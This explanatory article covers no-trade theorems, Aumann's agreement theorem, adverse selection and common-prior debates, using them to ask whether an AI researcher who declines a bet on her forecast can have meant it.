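# No-trade theorems and adverse selection as rational grounds for refusing bets

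## What a bet asks of someone who states a belief

A no-trade theorem in economics shows that, under certain conditions, rational people will not bet or trade with each other merely because they have different information. Adverse selection means that the deals a person is offered tend to be worse than deals picked at random, because better-informed people choose which deals to offer. Both ideas bear on whether someone who states an opinion and then declines to bet on it can have meant what they said. Philosophers and statisticians have used bets to measure belief for about a century, and some economists treat a refusal to bet as a sign that the person is bluffing.

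Suppose an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher says there is an 80% chance that no AI system will complete a year-long scientific project without human help before 2029. A colleague offers to bet her at even money that one will, and she declines.

Credence is the probability that a person gives to a statement, written p. The researcher's credence that the capability will not arrive in time is 0.8. The bet amounts to a ticket that pays $1 if her statement turns out true and nothing otherwise. The price of the bet, written q, is what the ticket costs, somewhere between 0 and 1, and at even money q is 0.5. The colleague, who proposes the bet, is the offerer; the researcher, who must accept or refuse it, is the responder. A buyer with credence p expects to win 1 − q with probability p and to lose q with probability 1 − p, so the expected gain on each ticket is

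p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

For the researcher that is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, or $30 on a ticket that costs $50 and pays $100.

The colleague is selling the ticket, so he expects to gain only if his credence that the capability will fail to arrive is below 0.5. He may have reached that credence by weighing the same public papers differently. Or he may have private information, meaning evidence about the event that one party has and the other lacks, such as test results from a model that nobody outside his company has seen. The researcher often cannot tell which. Risk aversion, the size of the stake and worry about reputation are separate reasons to refuse a bet, and the researcher in this example has none of them.

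### From refusal to insincerity

The case against her looks simple:

1. Someone who sincerely holds a credence of 0.8 in a statement expects to gain from buying a ticket on it at 0.5.
2. People take a bet from which they expect to gain, unless they have some separate reason to turn it down.
3. The researcher turned the bet down and had no separate reason.
4. So she does not sincerely hold a credence of 0.8.

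The economist Bryan Caplan has drawn this sort of conclusion about intellectuals in general. In a 2016 post on the economics website Econlib, he recalled thinking of betting as something like playing with matches until he met the economist Robin Hanson. He used to think that people who bet were fools, but had come to think that people who don't bet are knaves, and that intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs are "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards".

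Caplan gave more of his reasoning in a 2021 Econlib post, where he called his position modest. He wrote that bets make people state their claims clearly and give them more to lose by being wrong. In his view, a single bet proves little, but a long record of winning is a strong sign of good judgment, and refusing to bet at all shows that "deep down" you know that you don't know what you are talking about. That last claim covers people who refuse every bet, not someone who refuses one bet from one colleague, whereas his 2016 slogan makes no such distinction.

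Caplan was arguing with Tyler Cowen, another economist, who by Caplan's account believed that bets are no evidence of who is right. Caplan reported Cowen's main argument as being that anyone with real foresight should be running a successful hedge fund. Caplan answered that a person can be right about next year's unemployment rate and still have no reason to buy shares, because share prices may already reflect the same forecast. A direct bet on unemployment avoids that problem. Caplan wrote that he would profit from such a bet as long as he was right and the other person disagreed.

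This is premise 1 in everyday language, except that Caplan's bettor profits if he *is* right, or, as he also put it, if he genuinely *knows* one disputed fact, while the researcher has only a credence, and her expected gain is $30 only as long as that credence stays at 0.8. Caplan also said he expected his record to reach 22 wins out of 22 within two weeks. Hearing that from someone offering a bet is a fairly good reason to reconsider the belief at stake. J Mann, a reader of the Econlib post, replied with a similar story about making three or four teenage bets against a brother, being completely sure each time, and losing them all. For under $10, Mann learned that when the brother was willing to bet, he was probably right.

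Cowen also worried that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* His first reaction was that it would tax false ideas. On reflection, he granted that it would also tax thinking out loud, but then narrowed this to people who think out loud and refuse to back down when their listeners offer constructive criticism. So if the researcher takes the colleague's offer as a sign that she has missed something and stops saying 80%, she has followed the rule "bet or update", and Caplan would seem to have no remaining objection.

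### The missing premise

Premises 1 and 2 concern the researcher's credence when she decides about the bet, but the conclusion concerns her credence when she made the statement. Between those two times, a colleague offered her the bet. To reach the conclusion, the accuser must add the premise that *being offered the bet leaves the credence unchanged*. Accusers seldom state this premise, and it is the one that the theory of no-trade and adverse selection puts in doubt.

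The philosophers Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, set out the difficulty with some care. Their target was the betting interpretation of belief, which identifies a person's credence with the ratio of price to prize at which the person would take either side of a bet. They argued that a person's willingness to bet depends on the credence she would have if she were in a position to bet, and that this can differ from the credence she has now. Leaving aside bets that themselves affect the outcome (someone who bets on falling asleep tonight may lie awake because of it), their condition for accepting a bet on a statement A at price q comes to

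q ≤ P(A | an opportunity to bet on A).

The right-hand side is the credence in A given that the opportunity to bet has come up. It equals P(A) only if the opportunity carries no information about A. An offer carries information if the researcher suspects that the person making it knows more than she does. Someone's acceptance of her own offer also carries information, so she cannot avoid the problem by naming a price and waiting for a taker.

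Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb had already defended the betting interpretation against the simplest examples of this kind in 2006. They pointed out that the credence that matters for action is the one a person has after hearing the offer, and that the person's bets do match that credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson replied that the whole purpose of offering bets was to find out the credence the person had before the offer. Their reply seems decisive for the charge of insincerity, because the accuser says that the researcher did not believe her statement when she made it, and a bet that shows only what she believes after the offer cannot establish that.

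A responder should also refuse some bets even when the offer gives them no reason to change their credence. Suppose a bookmaker offers you a bet on a statement, but you must agree to take either side before he tells you which one you have. The offer is not evidence for or against the statement, so your credence should stay the same. But you may well suspect that he knows more than you do and will give you the losing side. The added premise must therefore rule out that either the offer or the other party's choice of side would give the responder information about the statement.

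An offer to bet can in principle carry information about anything, so no particular class of statements is safe from this interference. For this reason, Rabinowicz and Eriksson rejected a comparison that a defender of the betting test might make with thermometers, which fail at extreme temperatures but are still trusted in between. They thought it too generous to the test. A particular situation can still be safe, such as a bet on a coin not yet tossed between two people who have both examined it.

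### Early doubts about the betting test

The people who developed the theory of subjective probability, the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, already knew all of this. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris, 1997) collects remarks by four of them, which together form a rough history.

The earliest is by the French mathematician Émile Borel, in a 1924 essay on a treatise on probability. His example was poker, where each player bets on his own hand against the other's. If an opponent proposes a large bet, people tend to believe that he has a good hand, or at least that he is not bluffing. Borel wrote that the bare fact of the bet "modifies the judgement which the bet is about". He thought that studying such games closely might open a new chapter in the theory of probability, and Morris suggests reading this as a proposal to create game theory for exactly this problem.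 Borel's remark also implies that the size of a bet is informative, so a colleague who offers to bet $20,000 tells the researcher more than one who offers to bet $20.

Two years later, in "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described the method of proposing a bet and seeing the lowest odds a person will accept. He called it fundamentally sound but listed several defects. Money is worth less to people the more of it they have, and some people enjoy the excitement of a bet while others dislike it. Also, "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter his state of opinion", which Ramsey compared to measuring an electric field by bringing in a charge that changes the field. Ramsey saw that the offer may change the belief, but in this passage he did not say why, and he did not mention an opponent who knows more. The sentence therefore does not support Morris's decision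 to count him among those who were explicit about private information.

In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti thought it "trivial and obvious" that betting reveals a person's probabilities, the philosopher Berkovitz reports in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*. According to Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, an ideal agent in his theory had to name a single price for each event, bet on the event at any lower price and bet against it at any higher one. In 1962 de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage conceded that nobody is willing to accept all these bets. They attributed this to real people not having thought the problem through as precisely as the ideal agent would.

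Two years after that, de Finetti added a footnote to the 1937 essay with a different explanation. He wrote that people who accept bets against an individual may have better information than he has, or may already know the outcome, and that this "would bring us to game theoretic considerations". By 1974, according to Berkovitz, he had come to prefer a scoring rule, partly because either side of a bet might exploit differences in information, competence or shrewdness. Under such a rule a person states a probability d and then receives a penalty, in the simplest version (1 − d)² if the event happens and d² if it does not. For someone with a credence of 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.16. Stating 0.95 raises it to about 0.18, and stating 0.5 raises it to 0.25, so the person does best by stating their actual credence. There is no opponent who can choose whether to accept a bet.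 It is a little odd that critics of non-bettors still use betting as the test of honest belief, when one of the test's inventors had moved to another partly for this reason.

One of the four remarks comes from the statistician John Hartigan's textbook *Bayes Theory* (1983), in a passage that Morris quotes. Suppose you are in a room full of knowledgeable meteorologists, you declare that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.95, and they all rush at you waving money. Hartigan asks whether you would not then modify the probability, and adds that people may not be willing to bet at all if they feel that others know more. He also asks why the presence of other people should be allowed to affect our probability. One answer is that you learn from the meteorologists' eagerness to bet rather than from their presence, since they were in the room before you spoke. Morris adds that you would probably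 want to revise even if they had already shared all their data with you, because they are experts in reading the data and you are not.

### How much suspicion a refusal needs

Morris concluded that very little is needed to explain why people hesitate to bet at their own stated odds. They only have to think the other person might know more. The economist Truman Bewley, whom Morris cites in a note, had rejected explanations of this kind in 1986. He found mutual suspicion hard to reconcile with how very fond people usually seem to be of their own decisions. That is a fair point about psychology and may well be true of many people who refuse bets, but it has no bearing on whether someone who did take the offer as evidence would be reasoning correctly.

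A bigger difficulty is that "some" suspicion may not be enough to justify refusing. Any suspicion would make the researcher unwilling to pay the full 80 cents for her ticket, but the colleague is asking only 50. Suppose that, on hearing the offer, she thinks there is a 10% chance he already knows the capability will arrive, and that otherwise the offer gives her no evidence either way. Her credence falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the ticket is still worth more to her than its price. Her suspicion would have to reach 37.5% before her credence fell to 0.5 and the expected gain disappeared.

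## The no-trade theorem of Milgrom and Stokey

The researcher's threshold of 37.5% depended on a guess about how likely the colleague was to know more than she did. No-trade theorems don't require such a guess, because they apply to people who reason correctly about what each other's willingness to bet reveals, and who all know this about one another. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved the best-known version in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. Stating it exactly requires two ideas from game theory, information partitions and common knowledge.

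### Information partitions and common knowledge

Suppose the world is in one of four states, a, b, c or d, each with a probability of 1/4. The researcher can tell from her evidence whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, but she cannot tell apart the states within each group. The colleague can tell only whether the state is d, so his groups are {a, b, c} and {d}. A division of the states into groups like this is called an information partition, and each group is a cell. A person knows a fact if it holds in every state of the cell they are in. In state a, for example, both know that the state is not d.

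Partitions require people to reason well enough to learn from what they don't observe. If the colleague would have heard an alarm in state d, he must conclude from the silence that the state is a, b or c. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, compares people who reason like this to Sherlock Holmes, who drew a conclusion from a dog that didn't bark in the night. He thinks most people in an economy are more like Dr. Watson.

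A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them mentions it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

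In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Aumann (1976) gave a way to check for common knowledge using partitions. One starts from the true state and marks every state that either person considers possible. For each marked state, one then marks every state that either person would consider possible if it were the true state, and repeats this until there are no new states to mark. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in all the marked states.

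In his paper, Aumann uses the four states above to show how much knowledge and common knowledge can differ. Suppose a statement is true in a and d and false in b and c, and the true state is a. The researcher's credence in the statement is 1/2 and the colleague's is 1/3. She knows his credence because it is 1/3 in both a and b, and he knows hers because it is 1/2 in every state. But his credence is not common knowledge. He considers c possible, and in c she would consider d possible, where his credence would be 1. So he cannot be sure that she knows his credence, although she does. Starting from a, the marking procedure reaches b and c, and then d from c, so it marks all four states.

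### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their credences in a statement are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. The set of marked states, M, consists of whole cells of the researcher's partition. If her credence is r in each of those cells, the probability of the statement given M is also r, because it is a weighted average of her credences in the cells. M also consists of whole cells of the colleague's partition, so if his credence is s throughout M, the same probability equals s, and therefore r = s. In the four-state example, his credence is 1/3 in one cell and 1 in the other, which averages to 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as hers. Their credences can differ in state a only because his varies across M. Aumann thought the result mathematically trivial once the framework was in place, and wrote that he published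 it "with some diffidence".

His illustration was a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Two people each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their credences that the next toss will land heads are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each makes several tosses and neither knows how many the other made, one exchange may not be enough, since a credence of 2/3 could come from a single toss or from three heads in four. But the theorem implies that if they keep announcing their revised credences, the numbers will eventually match.

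A buyer and a seller can agree on a ticket at price q without telling each other their credences. At most, it becomes common knowledge that the buyer's credence is at least q and the seller's is at most q. Aumann's averaging still works. The buyer's credence is at least q in every cell of M, so the probability of the statement given M is at least q. By the same reasoning about the seller, it is at most q. It must therefore equal q, which is possible only if both credences are q in every cell. The expected gain on the ticket, p − q, is then zero for both of them. This argument covers two people who share a prior and care only about expected money. Milgrom and Stokey proved the result for any number of people, for people who dislike risk, and for some cases in which priors differ.

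### What the theorem states

Milgrom and Stokey began with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. They asked whether he should use it to speculate in grain futures or assume that prices already reflect so much information that his report is worthless.

In their model, a state of the world has two parts, θ and x. θ covers everything that affects people's wealth or tastes, such as the size of the harvest, while x consists of signals that matter only as evidence about θ. Each trader has an endowment that depends on θ, a utility function, a prior probability for every combination of θ and x, and an information partition. A trade t lists what each trader receives or gives up in each state. It is feasible if, in every state, traders together receive no more than they give up and nobody gives up more than they have. A trade whose terms depend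 only on θ is a θ-trade. The colleague's bet is a θ-trade in which θ is whether the capability arrives before 2029.

The theorem has four premises:

1. Every trader is weakly risk-averse, which means that they never prefer a gamble to getting its average payoff for certain. People who care only about expected money (risk-neutral people) meet this condition.
2. The initial allocation is Pareto-optimal relative to θ-trades. Before any signals arrive, no feasible θ-trade would raise one trader's expected utility without lowering another's.
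3. The traders have concordant beliefs: p₁(x | θ) = p₂(x | θ) = … = pₙ(x | θ) for every x and θ.
4. When the traders come to trade, it is common knowledge that t is a feasible θ-trade and that each of them likes it at least as much as no trade.

It follows that every trader is indifferent between t and no trade. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, meaning they always prefer receiving a gamble's average payoff for certain to taking the gamble, then t is the zero trade. The result holds whether people trade on an exchange, through a broker or directly with each other.

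The second premise removes the ordinary reasons for trading. A farmer whose income depends on the harvest may want to sell her grain in advance to someone better able to bear the risk, but under this premise she has already done so. The only remaining reason is what Milgrom and Stokey call the "hope of finding an advantageous bet". For two risk-neutral people, the premise means that before the signals arrived, they had the same credence in θ or had already bet with each other as much as they could.

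Concordance is a weaker condition than a common prior. Suppose two people agree that an AI model has a 60% chance of passing some test if the capability will arrive in time, and a 10% chance if it will not. One starts with a credence of 0.2 that it will arrive and the other with 0.5. If the model passes, the first moves to 0.6 and the second to about 0.86. They still disagree about the capability, but they agree about how strongly the test result supports it. Milgrom and Stokey found that an even weaker condition is enough when all the information is public. The traders need only agree on how many times more likely each signal is under one value of θ than under another.

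### The proof

The proof assumes that some trader expects to gain from the trade and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose premise 4 holds for a trade t, and let R be the set of states that Aumann's procedure would mark. In every state in R, each trader expects to do at least as well with t as without it. Suppose also that one trader expects to do strictly better.
2. Go back to the time before the signals arrived and consider the plan "carry out t if the state turns out to be in R, and otherwise do nothing". R consists of whole cells of every trader's partition, so everyone will know whether it has occurred. On average over all the cells, the plan leaves no trader worse off, and it leaves one of them better off.
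3. This plan is not a θ-trade, because whether R occurs depends on the signals. So replace what each trader would get under each value of θ with its average, t(θ) × P(R | θ). Since their beliefs are concordant, the traders all agree on P(R | θ), and the amounts still balance. Since they are risk-averse, none of them minds receiving the average instead of the gamble.
4. The traders now have a feasible θ-trade that, before the signals arrived, would have made one of them better off and nobody worse off. By premise 2 there is no such trade. So nobody can expect to gain from t, and everyone is indifferent.

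If the traders are strictly risk-averse, t must be zero. Otherwise, they could have agreed beforehand to half of the averaged trade. A strictly risk-averse person who likes the averaged trade at least as much as no trade likes half of it better than no trade, so this would again contradict premise 2.

For example, suppose step 3 is applied to a $100 even-money bet on the capability, and R has a probability of 0.3 if the capability arrives in time and 0.1 if it does not. The averaged trade pays the capability's backer $30 if it arrives in time and costs the backer $10 if it does not. If both sides would welcome the $100 bet in every state of R, they would both have welcomed this smaller, lopsided bet before anyone had private information. Without concordance, they might disagree about the 0.3 and the 0.1, and then they could not agree on the terms of the smaller bet.

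The result also follows from a principle that Geanakoplos treats as central to this literature, that more information never makes a rational person worse off on average. A trader with private information could always ignore it and not trade, so in equilibrium a plan that uses the information must do at least as well, on average, as not trading. This is true of every trader, and because the initial allocation was Pareto optimal, none of them can do better than that without another doing worse.

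### An example with five signals

Milgrom and Stokey illustrated the theorem with two risk-neutral agents, here called Ann and Ben, who share a prior over two outcomes, A and B, and five signals. Someone proposes a bet in which Ben pays Ann $1 if the outcome is A and Ann pays Ben $1 if it is B. The second and third columns of the table give the prior probability of each combination of signal and outcome. The remaining columns show which signals Ann and Ben can tell apart, and each agent's resulting credence in winning.

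| Signal | With outcome A | With outcome B | Ann knows it is | Ann's chance of winning | Ben knows it is | Ben's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 5/9 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 5/9 | 2 or 3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2/3 | 2 or 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2/3 | 4 or 5 | 5/9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 1/5 | 4 or 5 | 5/9 |

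Suppose the signal is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4. These two signals have a total probability of 0.20 with outcome A and 0.10 with outcome B, so she puts her chance of winning at 2/3. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, and by the same arithmetic he puts his chance at 2/3. If both are naive, meaning they consult only their own signals, they accept the bet, and each expects to gain about 33 cents.

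Suppose Ann has what Milgrom and Stokey call first-order sophistication. She considers what she would learn from Ben's acceptance, but assumes he is naive. At signal 3 his chance of winning is 2/3, and at signal 4 it is 5/9, so he would accept in either case. She therefore learns nothing new from his acceptance, and she accepts. Ben reasons about her in the same way and accepts too.

This kind of reasoning does protect Ann in one situation, when she knows that the signal is 1 or 2. She would realise that Ben refuses at signal 1, where his chance is only 1/5, so his acceptance would mean that the signal was 2. Her own chance there is 0.05 out of 0.20, or 1/4, so she would refuse. But she overlooks that Ben may be protecting himself too.

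An agent with rational expectations takes this into account:

1. Ben refuses at signal 1. So when Ann knows that the signal is 1 or 2, she refuses as well, for the reason just given.
2. Ann refuses at signal 5, where her chance is 1/5. So when Ben knows that the signal is 4 or 5, her acceptance would mean that it was 4, where his chance is 1/4, and he refuses.
3. When Ann knows that the signal is 3 or 4, she now sees that Ben will accept only if it is 3. At signal 3 the two outcomes have the same probability, 0.05 each.

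If the bet goes ahead, Ann and Ben therefore each have a 1/2 chance of winning. Since they are risk-neutral, they are indifferent to betting. If they were even slightly risk-averse, both would refuse. The two halves of the theorem cover these two cases.

Ann could correctly announce, before anyone mentioned a bet, that her credence in A was 2/3. She could still be right to refuse an even-money bet on A a moment later, because her credence in A given that Ben accepts the bet is only 1/2.

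Ann is right to refuse only because Ben reasons as carefully as she does. If he were naive, he would accept at signal 4 as well as at signal 3. Ann would then win two times out of three, so she should take the bet.

At signal 3, Ann and Ben each know from their own signals alone that the bet looks good to both of them. But this is not common knowledge. Ann thinks the signal may be 4. At signal 4, Ben would think it might be 5, and at signal 5 Ann would refuse. So Ann does not know that Ben knows that the bet looks good to her. This gap allows naive and first-order agents to bet with each other. Rational expectations close it, since an agent who trades must already have accounted for what everyone else's agreement reveals.

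In this example, no price would leave both Ann and Ben expecting to gain, so the common reply to people who refuse a bet, "Name your own odds," does not help. Suppose Ben offers Ann a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the outcome is A. She would consider buying only when she knows that the signal is 3 or 4, where her credence in A is 2/3. When Ben knows that the signal is 4 or 5, he can infer from her interest that it is 4. The ticket is then worth 75 cents, and he won't sell it for 60. Ann can work this out, so she knows that he will sell only at signal 3, when the ticket is worth 50 cents, and she declines.

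In a footnote, Milgrom and Stokey report that the economist Milton Harris called their result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark, "I'd never join any club that would have me for a member." Groucho treats the club's willingness to admit him as evidence that it isn't worth joining, much as Ann treats Ben's willingness to bet as evidence that she shouldn't. Unlike in the joke, the reasoning in the theorem runs both ways, because Ben also treats Ann's willingness to bet as evidence that he shouldn't.

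Beliefs may still change a lot when nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey also considered markets that are open both before and after the signals arrive, and showed that there is always an equilibrium in which the change in prices reveals everything the traders know between them. In the example, tickets on A and on B would each start at 50 cents. Signal 4 is three times as likely with outcome A as with outcome B, so it would raise the price of the ticket on A to 75 cents. Ann and Ben would both move to a credence of 0.75, and neither would buy or sell. Each could then forget their own signal, because the price change already includes all the relevant information from it. Milgrom and Stokey admitted that this raises awkward questions, such as why anyone would gather information they cannot profit from.

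### Related results by Kreps, Tirole, and Geanakoplos and Sebenius

Economists proved several similar theorems at about the same time. Geanakoplos writes that the theorems are all "pretty much the same" when everyone's information takes the form of a partition, and that they then follow from a single theorem. They differ in their assumptions about how people learn from each other.

The earliest such result is by the economist David Kreps (1977). According to later accounts, *A note on "fulfilled expectations" equilibria* showed that pure speculation is impossible among traders who draw correct conclusions from the market price. Geanakoplos points out that traders in such a market need not know who else is trading or how much, so the result does not require each person's actions to be common knowledge. A person can learn from the price even if they have never met the other side of the bet.

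Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, gave a short proof of Kreps's result. He defined a purely speculative market as one in which gains and losses add up to zero and nobody can use the market as insurance, because what people already own is unrelated to how the asset will perform. Every trader can stay out, so each must expect a gain of at least zero, given the price and their own signal. Averaged over the possible signals, each trader's expected gain given the price alone is also at least zero. Because all traders' gains add up to zero, each average must be exactly zero, so no signal can lead a trader to expect a gain. Risk-averse traders therefore stay out, while risk-neutral traders may trade but expect nothing from it. Tirole assumed a common prior, which is a stronger premise than concordance.

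Tirole added the possibility of resale. Someone might pay more for a share than they think its dividends are worth because they hope to sell it later to someone more optimistic. For the same reason, a person might buy a ticket on a prediction market without believing the event will happen. Tirole showed that the hope of resale can support a price bubble if traders look only one period ahead. If they plan over the whole future, each must intend to sell and leave at some point. There are only finitely many traders, so they cannot all succeed, and the bubble disappears in equilibrium.

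Tirole also gave an example that closely resembles the researcher's situation. A speaker at a seminar states a proposition. Some members of the audience know nothing about it and won't bet against someone who has been working on the topic. Others have a counterexample in mind and would happily bet. The speaker can tell that anyone willing to bet has a counterexample, and so refuses to bet. The speaker may be 90% sure of the proposition and still be right to turn down everyone in the room. This contradicts Caplan's claim about people who refuse every bet, at least when the only possible opponents are in the audience.

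Milgrom and Stokey assumed that the traders' willingness to trade had become common knowledge, but did not describe how this might happen. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models a conversation in which two people discuss whether a proposed bet is acceptable. If they have the same prior and each knows what kinds of evidence the other could have, the discussion reveals enough of their private information to make the bet unacceptable. Neither has to disclose any evidence, or even a credence.

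When the signal is 3, Ann and Ben can take turns saying whether they would still accept the even-money bet. Ann says yes, so Ben learns that the signal is not 5. Ben also says yes. He would have said no at signal 1, and also at signal 4, because with 5 ruled out he would have known that his chance of winning was only 1/4. Ann now knows that the signal is 2 or 3, and since she already knew that it was 3 or 4, it must be 3. She tells Ben that she is now indifferent to the bet. At signal 2 she would have refused instead, so Ben now knows that the signal is 3 too.

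## The premises of the theorem and what happens when they fail

If the premises of Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem hold, Ann and Ben cannot both expect to gain from the same bet. This does not imply that Ann should refuse a bet Ben offers her, because under those premises he would have had hardly any reason to offer it.

Suppose the researcher's colleague shares her prior, wants nothing from a bet except the winnings, and knows that she reasons as carefully as he does. He can work out that he would gain nothing, on average, if she accepted. If making the offer has any downside for him, even the time it takes to write a message, he won't make it. So when he makes a sincere offer in front of other people, at least one premise is probably false, and the researcher cannot defend a refusal just by citing the theorem.

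She needs to know which premise has failed. If the colleague started from a different prior, or simply enjoys betting, the ticket is worth as much to her as it was before he spoke, and she should buy it. If he has seen test results and hopes she won't ask herself why he wants to bet, the ticket may be worth much less than 50 cents. In that case, the failed premise is that each knows the other to be a careful reasoner. The theorem's reasoning still helps her, because he is counting on her to neglect it.

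### Different priors and different readings of the evidence

The theorem allows two people to have different priors, but only if they have already made every bet on those differences that both would accept. The researcher and her colleague have made no such bets. Suppose that, given the same evidence, her credence is 0.8 and his is 0.4. If a bet pays $1, they both expect to gain by trading it at any price between 40 and 80 cents, even without private information.

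People who start with the same credence can also interpret the same evidence differently, which means their beliefs are not concordant. Milgrom and Stokey showed that when a signal is public, agreement about likelihood ratios is both necessary and sufficient to prevent new trades, at least for traders with smooth utility functions. Suppose the researcher and the colleague both have a credence of 0.5 that the capability will arrive, and then a company publishes a benchmark result. He thinks the result is six times as likely if the capability will arrive as if it will not, so he moves to about 0.86. She thinks it is equally likely either way and stays at 0.5. He would now be willing to buy a ticket on the capability from her for 70 cents.

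Economists still usually assume common priors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why they let people have personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. Aumann's answer was that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Morris was not convinced. He thought perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors was a reductio. With common priors, people could never publicly disagree, even if they started with different information. But people publicly disagree all the time, so a theory that assumes common priors will fail to explain something important.

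Real people disagree in public, so at least one premise of Aumann's agreement theorem is false of them. It need not be the common prior, because they may instead be bad at learning from one another.

Some economists also worry that anything can happen in a model without common priors. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in arguing that there are limits, and simple bets illustrate one. At price q, a buyer with credence p expects to gain p − q on each ticket and a seller with credence s expects to gain q − s, so together they expect to gain p − s whatever the price. If their credences are 5 points apart and each needs to expect at least 3 cents per ticket to bother betting, no price will suit them both. The same calculation applies to the researcher, whose colleague offered even money after hearing her say 80%. If different priors are the whole explanation, their priors must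 be more than 30 points apart.

### Hanson's argument about where priors come from

Robin Hanson, the economist who changed Caplan's mind about betting, thinks a gap like this is hard to justify. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that most intellectuals think disagreement is rational and are surprised to learn that the theory often implies it isn't.

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) imagined two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. They attribute their disagreement to different priors. Hanson asked what each of them could believe about how those priors came about.

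To make the question precise, he gave each person a pre-prior, which is a probability distribution over the priors that everyone might end up with as well as over the state of the world. Write π for the first astronomer's pre-prior, p₁ and p₂ for the two astronomers' priors, and E for the event that the universe is infinite. Hanson required the first astronomer's prior to match what she would get by updating her pre-prior on the fact that she and the other astronomer ended up with these priors:

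π(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E).

He called this condition pre-rationality. Since p₂ does not appear on the right-hand side, she must believe that once she knows her own prior, the other astronomer's prior is no further evidence about the universe. If they had received each other's priors, the probability of E would, by the same condition, be p₂(E). If she thinks an infinite universe is equally likely whichever of them got which prior, then p₁(E) = p₂(E), which means their priors did not differ about E.

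To keep disagreeing, each astronomer has to believe that their own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only in situations where a smaller universe was more likely. Each must also believe that the other's prior has no such connection to the truth, except where it happens to vary with their own. Hanson pointed out that the usual explanations of why people differ don't support this. If there is a gene for optimism, siblings inherit it by chance, not because optimism is warranted. He thought much the same of attitudes that children pick up from the adults around them.

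The researcher may be sceptical because her teachers distrusted forecasts of rapid progress, while her colleague studied with enthusiasts. If she could just as easily have ended up in his department, she would have to think that ending up in her own made the capability less likely to arrive.

She could reject Hanson's condition. The pre-prior represents the beliefs of an imaginary earlier self, before she had any beliefs, and it isn't obvious why an actual person must be consistent with a self who never existed. She could also accept the condition and argue that her teachers were better at producing true beliefs than his were. Hanson's argument allows this, but she would need evidence for it, which people who say "we just have different priors" seldom offer.

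### Caplan's question to experts

Caplan has a more practical way of disagreeing with people who know more than he does. In *The Anti-Hansonian Heuristic*, on his blog Bet On It, he gives the example of an economist who specialises in industrial organisation and has read far more of the current research on antitrust than he has. Caplan grants that the specialist has seen a lot of evidence that he hasn't, then asks what he himself would conclude if he had seen all of it.

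The specialist could reply that Caplan would come to agree with him, but Caplan says such people rarely claim this. Nine times out of ten, according to Caplan, a well-informed friend will admit that you would still disagree. One time in ten, he will insist that you would change your mind, and if you trust him, it is reasonable to adjust your belief immediately. Caplan adds that you can occasionally test this claim by asking to see the evidence and checking whether it changes your mind.

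The researcher could ask Caplan's question to find out whether she and her colleague disagree because of his evidence or because of their priors. Suppose he says his test results would lower her estimate from 80% to 30%. If she trusts his judgement of how she would react, she should move to 30% now, and she no longer has any reason to buy the ticket. If he says she would still be at 80%, his evidence is not the source of the disagreement, and the ticket is still worth 80 cents to her.

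Caplan was thinking of a friend in conversation, but the colleague wants to bet. If he admits to having evidence that would change her mind, he loses the chance to bet, so he has a motive to tell her that she would still disagree. She should ask him Caplan's question before anyone mentions money. An audit might also reveal that he lied, but not if the evidence is confidential.

Caplan expected Hanson to object that the heuristic lets everyone keep treating their own prior as special. He replied that it is almost impossible to convince people otherwise, and that his own prior really is special. Neither reply answers Hanson's argument, but the researcher can decide about the bet without resolving their dispute. As long as she keeps her prior, a disagreement about priors gives her a good reason to accept the bet. If Hanson persuades her to give up her prior, she should also stop giving 80% as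 her probability.

So if she wants to cite the theorem when she refuses, she has to give a reason to think the disagreement comes from her colleague's evidence. He may work with unreleased models, or he may have changed his mind suddenly without saying why. But if he has been offering everyone the same bet for five years based on arguments he has published, he probably weighs those arguments differently than she does.

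### Insurance, amusement and publicity

The theorem also assumes that people bet only to profit from what they know. Suppose the colleague expects to lose his job if the capability arrives. He can sell the researcher a ticket that pays only if it does *not* arrive, so that he makes money if it does, when he will need it. He may be happy to sell at 50 cents even if he thinks the ticket is worth 60, because he is in effect paying 10 cents for insurance.

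Amusement can have the same effect. If a bet gives the colleague $2 worth of fun, he might stake $10 at even money with only a 40% chance of winning. To stake $10,000 for the same $2 of fun, he would need at least a 49.99% chance. So someone might plausibly offer a small bet for fun, but not a large one.

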